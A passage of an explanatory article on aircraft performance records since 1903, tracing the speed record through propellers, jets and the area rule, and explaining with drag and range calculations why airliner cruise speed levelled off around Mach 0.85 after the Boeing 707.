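# Aircraft performance records since 1903 and why airliner cruise speed stopped rising around 1960

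## What the records measure and how fast they grew

Aircraft performance records are the greatest speeds, altitudes, distances and loads that aeroplanes have achieved. After the Wright brothers' first powered flights in December 1903, all four rose quickly for about sixty years. The speed record rose from 48 mph in August 1909 to 2,070 mph in May 1965. Airliners were slower, but their speeds also rose, from about 100 mph in the late 1920s to well over 500 mph by 1960.

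Airliner cruise speed has hardly changed since about 1960. A Boeing 787 cruises at about 0.85 times the speed of sound, only slightly faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958. Engineers did build faster airliners, and one of them, the Anglo-French Concorde, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but no airline flies a supersonic aircraft now. Writers on artificial intelligence, among others, often cite this plateau when they ask whether a fast-growing technology must eventually level off. What they can conclude from it depends on which measure stopped rising, when, and at what level.

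### Who ratifies a record

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) dates from 1905 and recognised its first speed record a year later, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 25.65 mph in Paris. In its general rules, it calls itself the sole international body in control of aeronautical records (FAI 2026). It keeps hundreds of records, divided by weight class and engine type, but only four "absolute" records that cover all aeroplanes: speed, altitude, distance and greatest payload.

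FAI (2024) lets pilots attempt the absolute speed record on either of two courses. On the 3 km course, the pilot makes four runs in alternating directions within 30 minutes, never more than 500 metres above the ground. On the 15 km course, the pilot makes two runs in opposite directions within 45 minutes. The pilot may not refuel or lose more than 100 metres of height between the approach and the finish, a limit that prevents diving to gain speed. A new record must beat the old one by 1%.

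The achieved speed is the average of the runs, and flying in both directions cancels the effect of the wind. If an aircraft flies through the air at speed V and the wind blows along the course at speed w, its ground speeds on the two runs are V + w and V − w, which average V.

Many lists of speed records begin with 6.82 mph, for 17 December 1903, a figure not corrected for wind. It is the Wright Flyer's speed over the ground, based on a flight of about 120 feet in about 12 seconds into a gusty wind. The Wrights estimated their speed through the air at 31 mph, so the headwind reduced their ground speed by some 24 mph. Growth rates calculated from 6.82 mph are therefore greatly inflated by the headwind.

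Ratified records also leave out many fast flights. Heini Dittmar flew a German rocket aircraft, the Messerschmitt Me 163A, at about 624 mph in October 1941. The flight was secret, and no ratified record clearly passed it until August 1947. Pete Knight reached 4,519 mph in the X-15, an American rocket plane, in 1967, which is about twice the official record today. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Who holds the altitude record for an airplane?*, the X-15 does not hold the altitude record either, because a bomber carried it aloft, which puts it in a different category from aircraft that take off under their own power. Since a speed record requires an observed flight and someone seeking certification, it gives only a minimum for how fast aircraft had flown by that date.

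### Top speed, cruise speed and four terms

The standing speed record dates from 28 July 1976. According to FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), Eldon Joersz and George Morgan of the US Air Force flew an SR-71 Blackbird, a reconnaissance aircraft, along a straight 25 km course at 80,600 feet, then turned round and flew it again. They averaged 3,529.56 km/h (2,193 mph), so each timed run took about 25 seconds. Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds* reports that other pilots flew the SR-71 faster, though not during sanctioned record attempts.

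Unlike a record, cruise speed is the speed an aircraft holds for most of a normal flight. An airliner must hold it for hours with a full cabin and fuel in reserve, at a cost that fares can cover. A record aircraft can sacrifice almost everything else for one number. For the payload record, for example, the FAI requires only that the aircraft lift its load to 2,000 metres within 20 minutes of take-off, so the crew can leave most of the fuel behind and carry cargo instead. Airliner designers cannot make such sacrifices, and four terms describe what they must balance.

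*Mach number* is speed divided by the local speed of sound. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so Mach 1 is about 760 mph at sea level but about 660 mph in the colder air where airliners cruise. The SR-71's record was Mach 3.3.

*Wave drag* is the extra air resistance from shock waves. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Shock waves form there, and drag climbs steeply as the aircraft nears Mach 1. An aircraft with enough thrust can overcome this drag, but it burns more fuel.

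*Lift-to-drag ratio* is lift divided by drag. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust an aircraft needs is its weight divided by this ratio. To stay level at constant speed, a 400,000 lb aircraft needs 20,000 lb of thrust throughout the trip if its ratio is 20, and 50,000 lb if its ratio is 8.

*Payload fraction* is the share of take-off weight that is passengers and cargo. An aircraft that weighs 400,000 lb at take-off and carries 60,000 lb of passengers and cargo has a payload fraction of 15%. Structure, engines and fuel make up the rest, so a design that burns more fuel on a given route can carry less payload.

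### Four series

The table gives the highest figure reached by the end of each year. The speeds are ratified records except in the first two rows.

| Year | Speed (mph) | Altitude (ft) | Distance without refuelling (miles) | Heaviest take-off weight (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 31 (Wrights' estimate) | – | under 0.2 | – |
| 1905 | 38 | 50 | 24 | 855 |
| 1913 | 127 | 20,079 | 635 | 8,995 |
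| 1929 | 358 | 41,795 | 4,989 | 123,457 |
| 1939 | 469 | 56,046 | 8,038 | 123,457 |
| 1947 | 651 | 56,046 | 11,235 | 400,000 |
| 1965 | 2,070 | 354,200 (X-15, air-launched) | 12,532 | 551,147 |
| 1977 | 2,193 | 123,523 | 12,532 | 833,000 |
| 2026 | 2,193 | 123,523 | 25,767 | 1,410,958 |

The altitude column seems to fall after 1965 only because the X-15 does not count towards the absolute record. Alexandr Fedotov set that record on 31 August 1977, when he flew a lightened MiG-25 fighter to 37,650 metres. FAI's *Alexandr Fedotov (URS)* still lists it as current. The speed and altitude records last rose about thirteen months apart.

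Distance and take-off weight kept rising much longer than speed. Since 1965 the distance record has doubled and the top take-off weight has grown by a factor of 2.6, while the speed record has risen by 6%. Steve Fossett set the current distance record in February 2006, when he flew alone from Florida around the world, past his starting longitude and on to Ireland. FAI's *Steve Fossett (USA)* gives the distance as 41,467.53 km. The heaviest aircraft in the table, the Soviet Antonov An-225 freighter, dates from the end of the 1980s. FAI has no absolute record for take-off weight, but it lists a closely related one for greatest payload, 253,820 kg (about 560,000 lb), from September 2001. Airliners are still gaining range. In July 2026 an Airbus A350-1000ULR flew 23,075 km nonstop from Melbourne to Toulouse on a test flight for the airline Qantas, compared with 21,601 km for the Boeing 777 that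 made the longest such flight in 2005.

Speed stopped rising around 1960 for airliners and in 1976 for record aircraft, but aviation as a whole kept advancing.

### The speed record by period

An annual growth rate needs two dated records and the time between them. Louis Blériot flew at 47.82 mph on 28 August 1909, and Maurice Prévost at 126.61 mph on 29 September 1913, which is 4.09 years later. The rate is

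(126.61 ÷ 47.82)^(1 ÷ 4.09) − 1 = 2.648^0.2445 − 1 ≈ 0.27,

or 27% a year. The same sum for the later periods gives the figures below, and the last column has the plain average gain in miles per hour.

| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | Growth per year | Gain per year (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–1913 | 47.8 to 126.6 | 27% | 19 |
| 1913–1939 | 126.6 to 469.2 | 5% | 13 |
| 1945–1965 | 606.4 to 2,070.1 | 6.5% | 75 |
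| 1965–1976 | 2,070.1 to 2,193.2 | 0.5% | 11 |
| 1976–2026 | 2,193.2 | 0 | 0 |

At 27% growth a year, the speed record doubles in about three years. Doubling takes about fourteen years at 5% and eleven at 6.5%. At 0.5%, the growth rate in the last active period, it would have taken well over a century. The table omits 1939 to 1945 because nobody ratified speed records during the war.

Growth was also uneven within the periods. The record rose by only about 3% a year from November 1945 to August 1955, then by 10% a year until May 1965. That decade was the last of serious growth and the fastest since before the First World War, so the record showed no sign of a slowdown in 1965.

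The 1976 record has stood for fifty years. The SR-71 last flew in 1999, although NASA has reportedly looked into flying one again (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026, *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*).

### The airliners' series

Airliner cruise speed rose in a few large steps. *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb, describes them roughly as doublings. The Ford Tri-Motor of the 1920s doubled the Wrights' speed of about 40 mph, and the Douglas DC-3 doubled it again. The big piston-engined airliners built after the Second World War nearly doubled the DC-3's speed. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, was nearly 50% faster than those, at about 500 mph.

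The next table compares typical cruise speeds with the speed record of the time. The cruise speeds are rounded because an airline can fly the same aircraft type faster or slower depending on its schedule and fuel costs.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruise speed (mph) | Speed record that year (mph) | Cruise speed as share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | about 100 | 278 | 36% |
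| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | about 190 | 441 | 43% |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1949 | 300 to 340 | 671 | about half |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | about 540 (Mach 0.8) | 1,404 | 38% |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | about 560 (Mach 0.85) | 2,070 | 27% |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | about 560 (Mach 0.85) | 2,193 | 26% |

Between 1926 and 1958, airliner cruise speed and the speed record grew at similar rates, about 5.4-fold and 5.0-fold. A forecaster in 1958 could reasonably have expected airliners to match the current record a couple of decades later. The record when the DC-3 entered service, 441 mph, was set in 1934 and became an ordinary airliner speed around 1960, when jets such as the 707 spread through the airlines. On the same pattern, the 1958 record of 1,404 mph should have been ordinary by the mid-1980s. Concorde came close, at 1,320 mph by AVweb's figure, but only 14 entered service.

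The last three rows cover the rest of the fleet. From the 707 to the 787, cruise speed rose by some 20 mph in 53 years. Airliners levelled off around 1960 at Mach 0.8 to 0.85, while military aircraft went on setting records until 1976 and levelled off at Mach 3.3, nearly four times as fast. Air forces were already routinely flying much faster when airliner speeds stopped rising, so a general inability to fly faster was not what held airliners back. Some of the effort went into efficiency. According to AVweb, aircraft flying at about the speeds of 1970 had become a third more efficient by the mid-2010s.

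### Miles per hour or per cent

The growth rates above are percentages, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* measures the same history in miles per hour. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies for discontinuous progress, meaning sudden jumps well ahead of the trend. It measures the size of a jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. For flight speed, it treated the trend as a straight line and looked for jumps of more than ten years.

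AI Impacts found one abrupt jump in the speed record. On 10 March 1956, Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, at 1,132 mph, beating the previous record of 822 mph. The record had grown by an average of 16 mph a year until then, so the 310 mph gain equaled about 19 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts also found that the record grew by an average of 129 mph a year from around that point until 1965.

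The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 129 mph a year depends on counting from the record before the Fairey Delta 2's, set in August 1955, so it includes the jump itself. Counting from Twiss's flight gives 103 mph a year, still more than six times the earlier rate. AI Impacts also decided that a new trend had begun at that point, which affects how later records are judged. The record of May 1965 beat its predecessor by 404 mph, a bigger step than the one in 1956. That step would equal 25 years of progress at the old rate, but it equals only three or four years at the new rate, so it does not count as a jump.

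The speed record grew by about 7% a year from 1906 to August 1955, and by about 10% a year from then until 1965. This acceleration is modest in percentage terms, although the average yearly gain in miles per hour rose eightfold. The jump of 1956 was a rise of 38%, close to the 37% rise in July 1910, when Léon Morane raised the record from 48 to 66 mph. The 1910 rise is barely visible on a chart in miles per hour because it was only 18 mph.

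The apparent leap in 1956 also warrants caution because AI Impacts used only official records, from a public list that it did not verify, and the official record at the time was far below the fastest speed flown. Chuck Yeager had flown the air-launched Bell X-1A at 1,650 mph in December 1953. Part of the leap was a jet that could take off under its own power catching up with speeds that rocket planes had already reached.

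It is hard to tell from a single series whether a straight line or a constant percentage fits the data better. A straight line understates how quickly the first aviators improved on one another, since 19 mph a year was an enormous gain when the record was 48 mph. A constant percentage soon gives speeds that are far too high once growth slows. The record is now 2,193 mph. A projection made in May 1965 for the end of 2026 would have put it at about 10,000 mph using AI Impacts' 129 mph a year, or about 100,000 mph using the 6.5% a year of the two preceding decades. The higher figure is more than five times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

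## How the speed record stalled with the propeller and restarted with the jet

Propeller aircraft held the speed record for its first 39 years. At the Reims air meeting of August 1909, Louis Blériot flew at 47.8 mph. On 26 April 1939, Fritz Wendel flew a Messerschmitt Me 209 at 469.2 mph. By then the record had almost stopped rising, and it did not rise again until aircraft had jet engines.

### Prizes and air ministries

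The main speed prize at Reims was a cup given by James Gordon Bennett, owner of the *New York Herald*. Races sold newspapers, and before 1914 a small team with a good engine could win a race. The French pilot Jules Védrines raised the speed record seven times in 1912.

After the First World War, governments took over much of the cost. US Army and Navy officers set five of the six records between October 1922 and November 1923. Seaplanes then held the record from 1927 to 1939, largely because of the Schneider Trophy, which the French industrialist Jacques Schneider had founded to encourage them. A seaplane can use miles of open water to take off, so its designer can give it small, low-drag wings. Italy's air force set up a squadron for high-speed flight, and Royal Air Force pilots flew Britain's racers. When the British government refused to pay for the 1931 contest, a wealthy widow, Lady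 Houston, gave £100,000.

Britain won that year and kept the trophy permanently. John Boothman averaged 340.1 mph over seven laps in a Supermarine S.6B, according to Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*. George Stainforth raised the record to 407.5 mph later that month. Francesco Agello of Italy reached 440.5 mph in October 1934 in a Macchi M.C.72.

The record rose by only 29 mph over the next four and a half years. It had risen by about 11% a year from 1920 to 1924 and by nearly 5% a year over the following decade, but it rose by only 1.4% a year from 1934 to 1939. Part of the reason may be that the Schneider contests and their funding had ended. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because piston-engined aircraft have gained very little speed since. In 2017, 78 years after the Me 209's record, Steve Hinton flew a modified P-51 Mustang, a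 Second World War fighter, at 531.5 mph, which was 13% faster.

### Why propellers lose efficiency

A propeller blade is a small wing that travels in a circle. Its lift points forward, and this is the thrust. The blade moves forward and round at the same time, so it meets the air faster than the rest of the aircraft does. If the aircraft flies at speed V and the tip goes round at speed U, the tip's speed through the air is

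√(V² + U²).

A shock wave forms on a propeller blade, as on a wing, before the tip reaches the speed of sound. Behind the shock wave, the thin layer of air next to the surface breaks away. The blade's lift falls, which reduces thrust, and its drag rises, so the engine needs more power to keep the propeller turning.

Stack, Draley and colleagues (1950) tested two-blade propellers in a wind tunnel at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government body that later became NASA. Once the blade tips passed Mach 0.91, the propellers' efficiency fell by 9 to 22% for each further increase of 0.1 in Mach number.

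At sea level, Mach 0.91 is about 690 mph. If an aircraft flies at 200 mph, its propeller tips can go round at about 660 mph before they reach that speed. This limit falls to 510 mph when the aircraft flies at 469 mph, and to 345 mph when it flies at 600 mph. A faster aircraft therefore needs a slower-turning or smaller propeller, which needs more blade area to absorb the same power. The M.C.72's engine produced about 3,100 horsepower and drove two propellers, one behind the other, turning in opposite directions.

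The power an aircraft needs also grows roughly with the cube of its speed, because drag grows roughly with the square of speed and power is drag times speed. Going from 440.5 to 469.2 mph takes about 21% more power. Going from 469 to 606 mph, the speed of the first jet record, takes more than twice as much, even without counting propeller losses or wave drag on the wings.

Engineers had anticipated this problem since the First World War, when propeller tips were already nearing the speed of sound on aircraft that flew at less than 125 mph. Anderson reports that Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales built a wind tunnel for the US Army in 1918 that could reach 465 mph. In one set of tests, they found that the lift of a blade section dropped sharply at 350 mph. They also found that thinner sections kept their lift to higher speeds.

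Nobody knew the cause until 1934, when John Stack and Eastman Jacobs of the NACA photographed a shock wave above a wing section. The laboratory's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, dismissed it as an optical illusion because the air in the tunnel was moving slower than sound.

Propellers turned out to work well at higher speeds than many engineers had believed possible. In results first circulated in 1944, Stack and colleagues concluded that propellers could remain highly efficient at more than 500 mph at sea level. Delano and Carmel (1949) reported 88% efficiency at a forward speed of Mach 0.71 in *Investigation of the NACA 4-(5)(08)-03 Two-Blade Propeller*. In 1960 the Tupolev Tu-114, a Soviet airliner with propellers driven by gas turbines, set a class record of 545 mph.

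Still, propeller aircraft had a physical speed limit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mach 1*, a propeller on a Second World War fighter stopped producing thrust somewhere short of the speed of sound and acted as a brake. A Spitfire that reached Mach 0.9 in a dive lost its propeller and most of its engine cowling.

### How a turbojet avoids the limit

A turbojet takes in air at the front and compresses it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, a wheel of blades that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves through a nozzle at high speed, and the reaction pushes the engine forward.

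A jet engine's compressor also has spinning blades, but they turn inside a duct, and the intake can slow the air before it reaches them. The blades' speed through the air therefore need not rise with the aircraft's speed, whereas a propeller's does.

The turbojet also suits high speed because its thrust changes much less with speed than a propeller's does. A piston engine delivers roughly constant power, and thrust is useful power divided by speed, so thrust falls as the aircraft accelerates. At 80% propeller efficiency, 3,100 horsepower gives about 2,100 lb of thrust at 440 mph but only 1,550 lb at 600 mph. A turbojet that still produces 2,100 lb at 600 mph delivers about 3,400 horsepower, with no propeller losses to subtract.

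The turbojet is wasteful at low speed. The share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is 2V ÷ (V + J), where V is the speed of the aircraft and J is the speed of the exhaust. With an exhaust speed of 1,200 mph, that share is 29% at 200 mph and 67% at 600 mph. In the 1920s, when the record was below 360 mph and most aircraft flew far more slowly, this inefficiency was a good argument against the jet.

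### Whittle and von Ohain

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) describes a paper that Frank Whittle wrote as a cadet at the Royal Air Force's college. No aircraft had yet reached 500 mph. Whittle argued that aircraft could fly that fast or faster only in the thin air of the stratosphere, and only with a rocket or a gas turbine. He obtained a patent in 1930.

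The Air Ministry doubted that any available material could withstand the heat and stress, and thought the engine would burn too much fuel. Whittle formed a company, Power Jets, in 1936. An official report later found the jet uncompetitive with conventional engines. A month after that report, on 12 April 1937, Whittle first ran his engine, which raced out of control to 8,000 revolutions per minute before he could shut it down. The ministry began to support the work seriously only after war broke out, and by then Whittle had built a working engine for less than $60,000.

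Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, had a different motive. After a flight in a Junkers airliner in 1931, he disliked the noise and vibration and wanted flying to be as smooth as gliding. In 1936 he took his idea to the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, who wanted to make engines but knew he could not catch up with his rival Junkers in piston engines. Heinkel gave him a workshop, engineers and money. Von Ohain's first test engine ran on hydrogen, which avoided the combustion problems that delayed Whittle. On 27 August 1939 the Heinkel He 178 became the first turbojet aircraft to fly, four months after the Me 209's record.

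### Presumptive anomaly

The historian Edward Constant used the turbojet to explain why engineers sometimes abandon a technology that is still improving. He called the cause a "presumptive anomaly", which arises when science indicates that the present system will fail under future conditions, or that a radically different one will do much better, even though nothing has failed yet. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) summarises the case. From the mid-1920s to the mid-1940s, piston-engine power rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower and aircraft speeds doubled from 200 to 400 mph. Yet aerodynamic theory already indicated that propellers would not work normally near the speed of sound.

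This account fits Whittle well. When he received his patent, the speed record was 358 mph, and propeller aircraft would raise it by another 31%. The account fits von Ohain less well, because he objected to how piston engines felt, and Heinkel's motive was largely commercial. It also does not explain the scale of wartime production. Germany built about eight times as many jet engines as Britain, largely because it was short of the metals needed for piston engines and could build jet engines with unskilled labour, including thousands of slave labourers.

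John Stack drew a different conclusion from much the same science. According to Anderson, Stack calculated in 1933 that a streamlined propeller aircraft with a 2,300-horsepower engine could reach 566 mph. No piston-engined aircraft has yet set a ratified record that high. Whittle's choice therefore looks better in hindsight, but informed engineers could disagree at the time.

They can also presume an anomaly that never occurs. De Liso and colleagues describe IBM's attempt, from 1964 to 1983, to build computers from superconductors, which carry current without resistance. In the 1970s physicists warned that semiconductors were close to a plateau, but semiconductors kept improving for decades, and IBM abandoned the attempt.

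### Past Mach 1

The jet restarted the record in November 1945, when H. J. Wilson flew a Gloster Meteor at 606.4 mph, 29% faster than the Me 209. Progress then slowed again, and by October 1953 the record had reached only 755.1 mph, just under the speed of sound at sea level. Jets had no propeller, but shock waves still formed on their wings and fuselage. In November 1941 the Lockheed test pilot Ralph Virden had died in a dive test after shock waves formed over the wings of his P-38 fighter at Mach 0.675.

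One remedy was the swept wing, which the German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann had proposed at a conference in Rome in 1935. To a first approximation, only the part of the airflow at right angles to a wing's leading edge determines when shock waves form. On a wing swept back 35 degrees, that part is 82% of the aircraft's speed. If a straight wing forms shock waves at Mach 0.75, sweeping it back 35 degrees should, in theory, delay them until about Mach 0.92. Real wings gain less, because the flow near the fuselage and tips is more complicated.

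The swept wing had little immediate use at the speeds of 1935. Robert Jones of the NACA worked out the idea separately and finished his report in April 1945. A month later, according to Smithsonian magazine, a US mission that included the Boeing engineer George Schairer recovered wind-tunnel data on swept wings from a dry well at a German laboratory in Braunschweig. In 1948 a swept-wing fighter, the F-86 Sabre, raised the speed record to 670.8 mph.

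The Bell X-1, which made the first supersonic flight, had straight but very thin wings. Researchers needed it because airflow in the wind tunnels of the time broke down near Mach 1, and in 1947 they had no tunnel data above Mach 0.85. Anderson describes their substitutes, which included dropping models from a bomber and mounting small wings on a diving P-51. The NACA wanted a jet that would take off from the ground and approach Mach 1 gradually. The Army, which was paying for the aircraft, wanted a rocket that would pass Mach 1 early. On 14 October 1947 a bomber released the X-1 over California, and Chuck Yeager flew it to 700 mph, or Mach 1.06. The violent buffeting and loss of control that some engineers had feared did not occur.

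A rocket had enough thrust to overcome the drag, but the jet engines of about 1950 often did not, and sweeping the wings was not enough on its own. Wallace's *The Whitcomb Area Rule* describes how Richard Whitcomb of the NACA found out why. A new wind tunnel design with slotted walls let his team study air passing through the speed of sound, and the shock waves were larger than expected. Soon afterwards, Busemann, by then working in the same laboratory, gave a talk comparing streams of air near Mach 1 to pipes of constant width. At lower speeds a stream narrows as it accelerates, which makes room for the aircraft, but near Mach 1 it cannot narrow, so a bulge anywhere on the aircraft pushes air aside over a great distance.

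Whitcomb realised that wave drag near Mach 1 depends on how the aircraft's total cross-section changes from nose to tail, a principle known as the area rule. If a fuselage has a cross-section of 40 square feet and the wings add 15 where they join it, the air meets a sudden bulge of 15 square feet. Narrowing the fuselage to 25 square feet at that point keeps the total at 40 and removes the bulge. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Man Who Could See Air*, applying the rule cut the rise in drag near Mach 1 by half. The prototype of the Convair F-102, an American interceptor, failed to reach supersonic speed. After Convair rebuilt it with a fuselage that narrowed at the wings, it passed Mach 1 while climbing.

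More powerful engines helped too. The F-100 Super Sabre had an afterburner, which raised its thrust by half by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. An F-100 set the first supersonic speed record, 822 mph, in August 1955. Seven months later, Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2 at 1,132 mph, or about Mach 1.7. The Delta 2 had an afterburner and a thin triangular wing with leading edges swept back about 60 degrees. The steep rise in drag near Mach 1 had slowed progress on the record for a decade, and aircraft that could get past it could go much faster.

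### Stacked S-curves and the dates

Charts of technological progress often show a series of S-curves, in which each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off near its limit, while a successor starts lower and overtakes it. The change from propellers to jets roughly fits this pattern. Propeller aircraft speeds were levelling off from 1934 to 1939, and the first jets were not especially fast. According to Smithsonian magazine, the first American jet, the Bell P-59, was too slow to have trouble with shock waves. By the end of 1945, a jet held the speed record.

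The years after 1945 do not fit a single S-curve well. Such a curve has one period of fast growth, but jets had a sudden gain, then eight slow years, then their fastest sustained growth. Anyone who drew the curve in 1953 could reasonably have concluded that jets were levelling off at Mach 1. Several separate developments ended that slowdown: the swept wing from 1935, the area rule from 1951, and engine thrust that grew throughout. The chart also has no obvious place for the rocket-powered Me 163A, which was faster than the first jets to hold the record.

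A stack of curves also doesn't show who paid for each new technology. Newspapers and a rich widow could help fund a racing seaplane, but transonic wind tunnels and supersonic aircraft needed money from governments that expected to fight. DoD-NASA-DOT's *R & D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (1972), a joint US government study, identified 51 major advances in American aviation since 1925. It credited about 70% to military sponsorship and another 20% to civilian government agencies. The exact share is somewhat doubtful, because the study team chose the list itself and its task was to review what military research had contributed. The route from military research to airliners is easier to trace. After seeing the German data, Schairer told Boeing to stop work on a straight-winged jet. Boeing instead built the swept-wing B-47 bomber for the US Air Force, and the 707 airliner descended from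 it.

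## The Boeing 707 and the speed at which airliners settled

The British de Havilland Comet entered service before the 707, which was the most successful of the early jet airliners. The Comet opened a scheduled service from London to Johannesburg on 2 May 1952 and began flying to Tokyo in April 1953. According to NASA's *Quest for Performance*, the 10,200-mile journey to Tokyo took 36 hours by Comet and 85 hours by propeller aircraft. The Comet cruised at 490 mph at 35,000 feet, while the Lockheed Constellation, a leading piston-engined airliner, cruised at 331 mph at 23,000 feet.

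### From the Comet to the 707

The Comet carried only 44 passengers and could fly just 1,750 miles with all of them on board. In 1950, The Engineer expected it to cost about 20% less per ton-mile than the best airliners in service, because its speed would more than make up for the fuel it burned (*This week in 1950*). But Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, called the Comet a false start. It was much more expensive to run than a late-model Constellation and less productive, measured as seats multiplied by cruise speed. For a while its speed and comfort were unusual enough that the cost did not matter.

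Then three Comets broke up in flight, and the airlines withdrew the whole fleet in 1954. Engineers traced the accidents to metal fatigue. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin, which weakened the fuselage until it burst. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and the new version began the world's first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, according to Plane & Pilot's *Hawker Siddeley Comet 4*. Pan American began flying the 707 across the Atlantic three weeks later. De Havilland built only 74 of the new Comets.

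The Douglas DC-8, which looked almost identical to the 707, entered service in September 1959. A fully developed 707 could seat 189 passengers and fly 6,240 miles with its heaviest payload. It cruised most economically at 550 mph (Mach 0.83) and could cruise at up to 593 mph (Mach 0.87). Boeing built over 900 of the 707 airliners, and Douglas built over 550 DC-8s.

A 707 cost far more to buy than a propeller airliner, but it had more seats and flew faster. *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, written around 1960 by the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg, compared a 70-seat Douglas DC-7 averaging 270 knots (about 310 mph) over a whole trip with a 130-seat 707 averaging 450 knots (about 520 mph). On those figures, the 707 produced 3.1 times as many seat-miles an hour. Even if it cost twice as much to fly for an hour, each seat-mile would cost about a third less.

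Speed and low cost therefore went together. Goodmanson and Romberg wrote that, with one exception, every successful new airliner had lowered the seat-mile cost. They put the direct operating cost of long-range airliners (mainly crew, fuel, maintenance and depreciation) at under 1.5 cents a seat-mile. Rosenberg and colleagues give figures, in constant 1954 dollars, of 13.4 cents for a 1928 Fokker and 0.93 cents for the DC-8.

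The change still strained the airlines' finances, because they had to pay for the jets while they owned many propeller aircraft in good condition that they could no longer use on their main routes. Goodmanson and Romberg acknowledged the strain but expected jets to earn a much better return once airlines had learned to use them. The manufacturers had poorer prospects, because General Dynamics, Douglas and Boeing had all entered a market that, according to Time's *Aviation Jet Albatross*, might have supported one or two of them comfortably.

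### The range equation

In a jet, flying faster saves fuel as well as time, up to a point. The range equation, which engineers usually name after the French aviation pioneer Louis Breguet, shows why:

R = (V ÷ c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀ ÷ W₁).

R is the distance flown in cruise, V is the speed, and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. c is the engine's fuel consumption, in pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, and ln is the natural logarithm.

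The equation follows from a simple sum. An aircraft of weight W needs thrust of W ÷ (L/D), so it burns c × W ÷ (L/D) pounds of fuel an hour. In that hour it flies V miles. Its fuel per mile is therefore

c × W ÷ (V × L/D).

The logarithm comes in because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each mile takes a little less than the one before.

If a jet's fuel consumption per unit of thrust, c, stays the same, its fuel use per mile is inversely proportional to speed multiplied by lift-to-drag ratio. A jet that flies 10% faster with the same lift-to-drag ratio therefore uses 9% less fuel per mile. In practice c rises somewhat with speed, so the gain is smaller. A piston-engined aircraft gains nothing from the extra speed, because its fuel consumption depends on power, which is thrust multiplied by speed. Speed therefore cancels out, and fuel use per mile depends only on the lift-to-drag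 ratio.

Jet designers therefore had a good reason to raise cruise speed as long as the lift-to-drag ratio did not fall much, but it falls sharply near Mach 1. Concorde's ratio was far lower than the 707's, though its speed made up much of the difference.

### The drag rise

Shock waves begin to form on a wing soon after the aircraft passes its critical Mach number, the speed at which air somewhere on the wing first reaches the speed of sound. According to Embry-Riddle's *Performance Envelopes*, a chapter of an aerospace engineering textbook, the shock waves strengthen as the aircraft speeds up, and the disturbed air behind them can eventually shake the whole aircraft. No airliner can cruise with this shaking, known as buffeting, whatever the price of fuel.

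Designers can make a first estimate of the extra drag from Lock's fourth-power law, a rule of thumb for early design work:

extra drag coefficient = 20 × (M − M꜀)⁴.

M is the Mach number and M꜀ is the critical Mach number. A drag coefficient is drag divided by the wing area and by the pressure of the oncoming air. Above the critical Mach number, the extra drag coefficient is proportional to the fourth power of M − M꜀, so it rises sixteenfold when that difference doubles.

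The next table applies the rule to an illustrative airliner with a critical Mach number of 0.75 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 at Mach 0.80. That ratio is realistic, since NASA estimates the best ratio at about 18 for the Boeing 747 and just over 19 for the 707. The calculations assume that c is constant and that the pilot flies higher at higher speeds to keep the wing's lift coefficient at 0.5.

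| Mach number | Drag added by shock waves | Lift-to-drag ratio | Mach number × lift-to-drag ratio | Fuel per mile compared with Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | under 1% | 18.0 | 14.4 | – |
| 0.83 | 3% | 17.6 | 14.6 | 1% less |
| 0.85 | 7% | 16.9 | 14.3 | about the same |
| 0.88 | 21% | 15.0 | 13.2 | 9% more |
| 0.90 | 37% | 13.2 | 11.9 | 21% more |
| 0.95 | 116% | 8.4 | 8.0 | 81% more |

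An airliner that speeds up from Mach 0.80 to 0.88 flies 10% faster, at 581 mph instead of 528. It would burn the same amount of fuel per mile if its lift-to-drag ratio fell by 9%, but the ratio falls by 17%, from 18 to 15, so it burns more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft weighs 250,000 lb on average and c is 0.8. Cruising 3,000 miles at Mach 0.80 then takes 5 hours 41 minutes and burns 63,130 lb of fuel. At Mach 0.88 it takes 5 hours 10 minutes and burns 68,870 lb. The airline saves 31 minutes but pays for 5,740 lb of extra fuel, which weighs as much as nearly 30 passengers with their luggage. If the aircraft is already at its maximum take-off weight, the airline has to carry fewer passengers to make room for that fuel.

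The next step, from Mach 0.88 to 0.95, saves another 23 minutes but has a much larger fuel penalty, about 45,000 lb. Goodmanson and Romberg saw no point in an airliner that flew just above Mach 1 either, because efficiency drops so abruptly there. They thought the next useful speed was Mach 2 or 3, more than double the starting point of about Mach 0.85.

### The cost index

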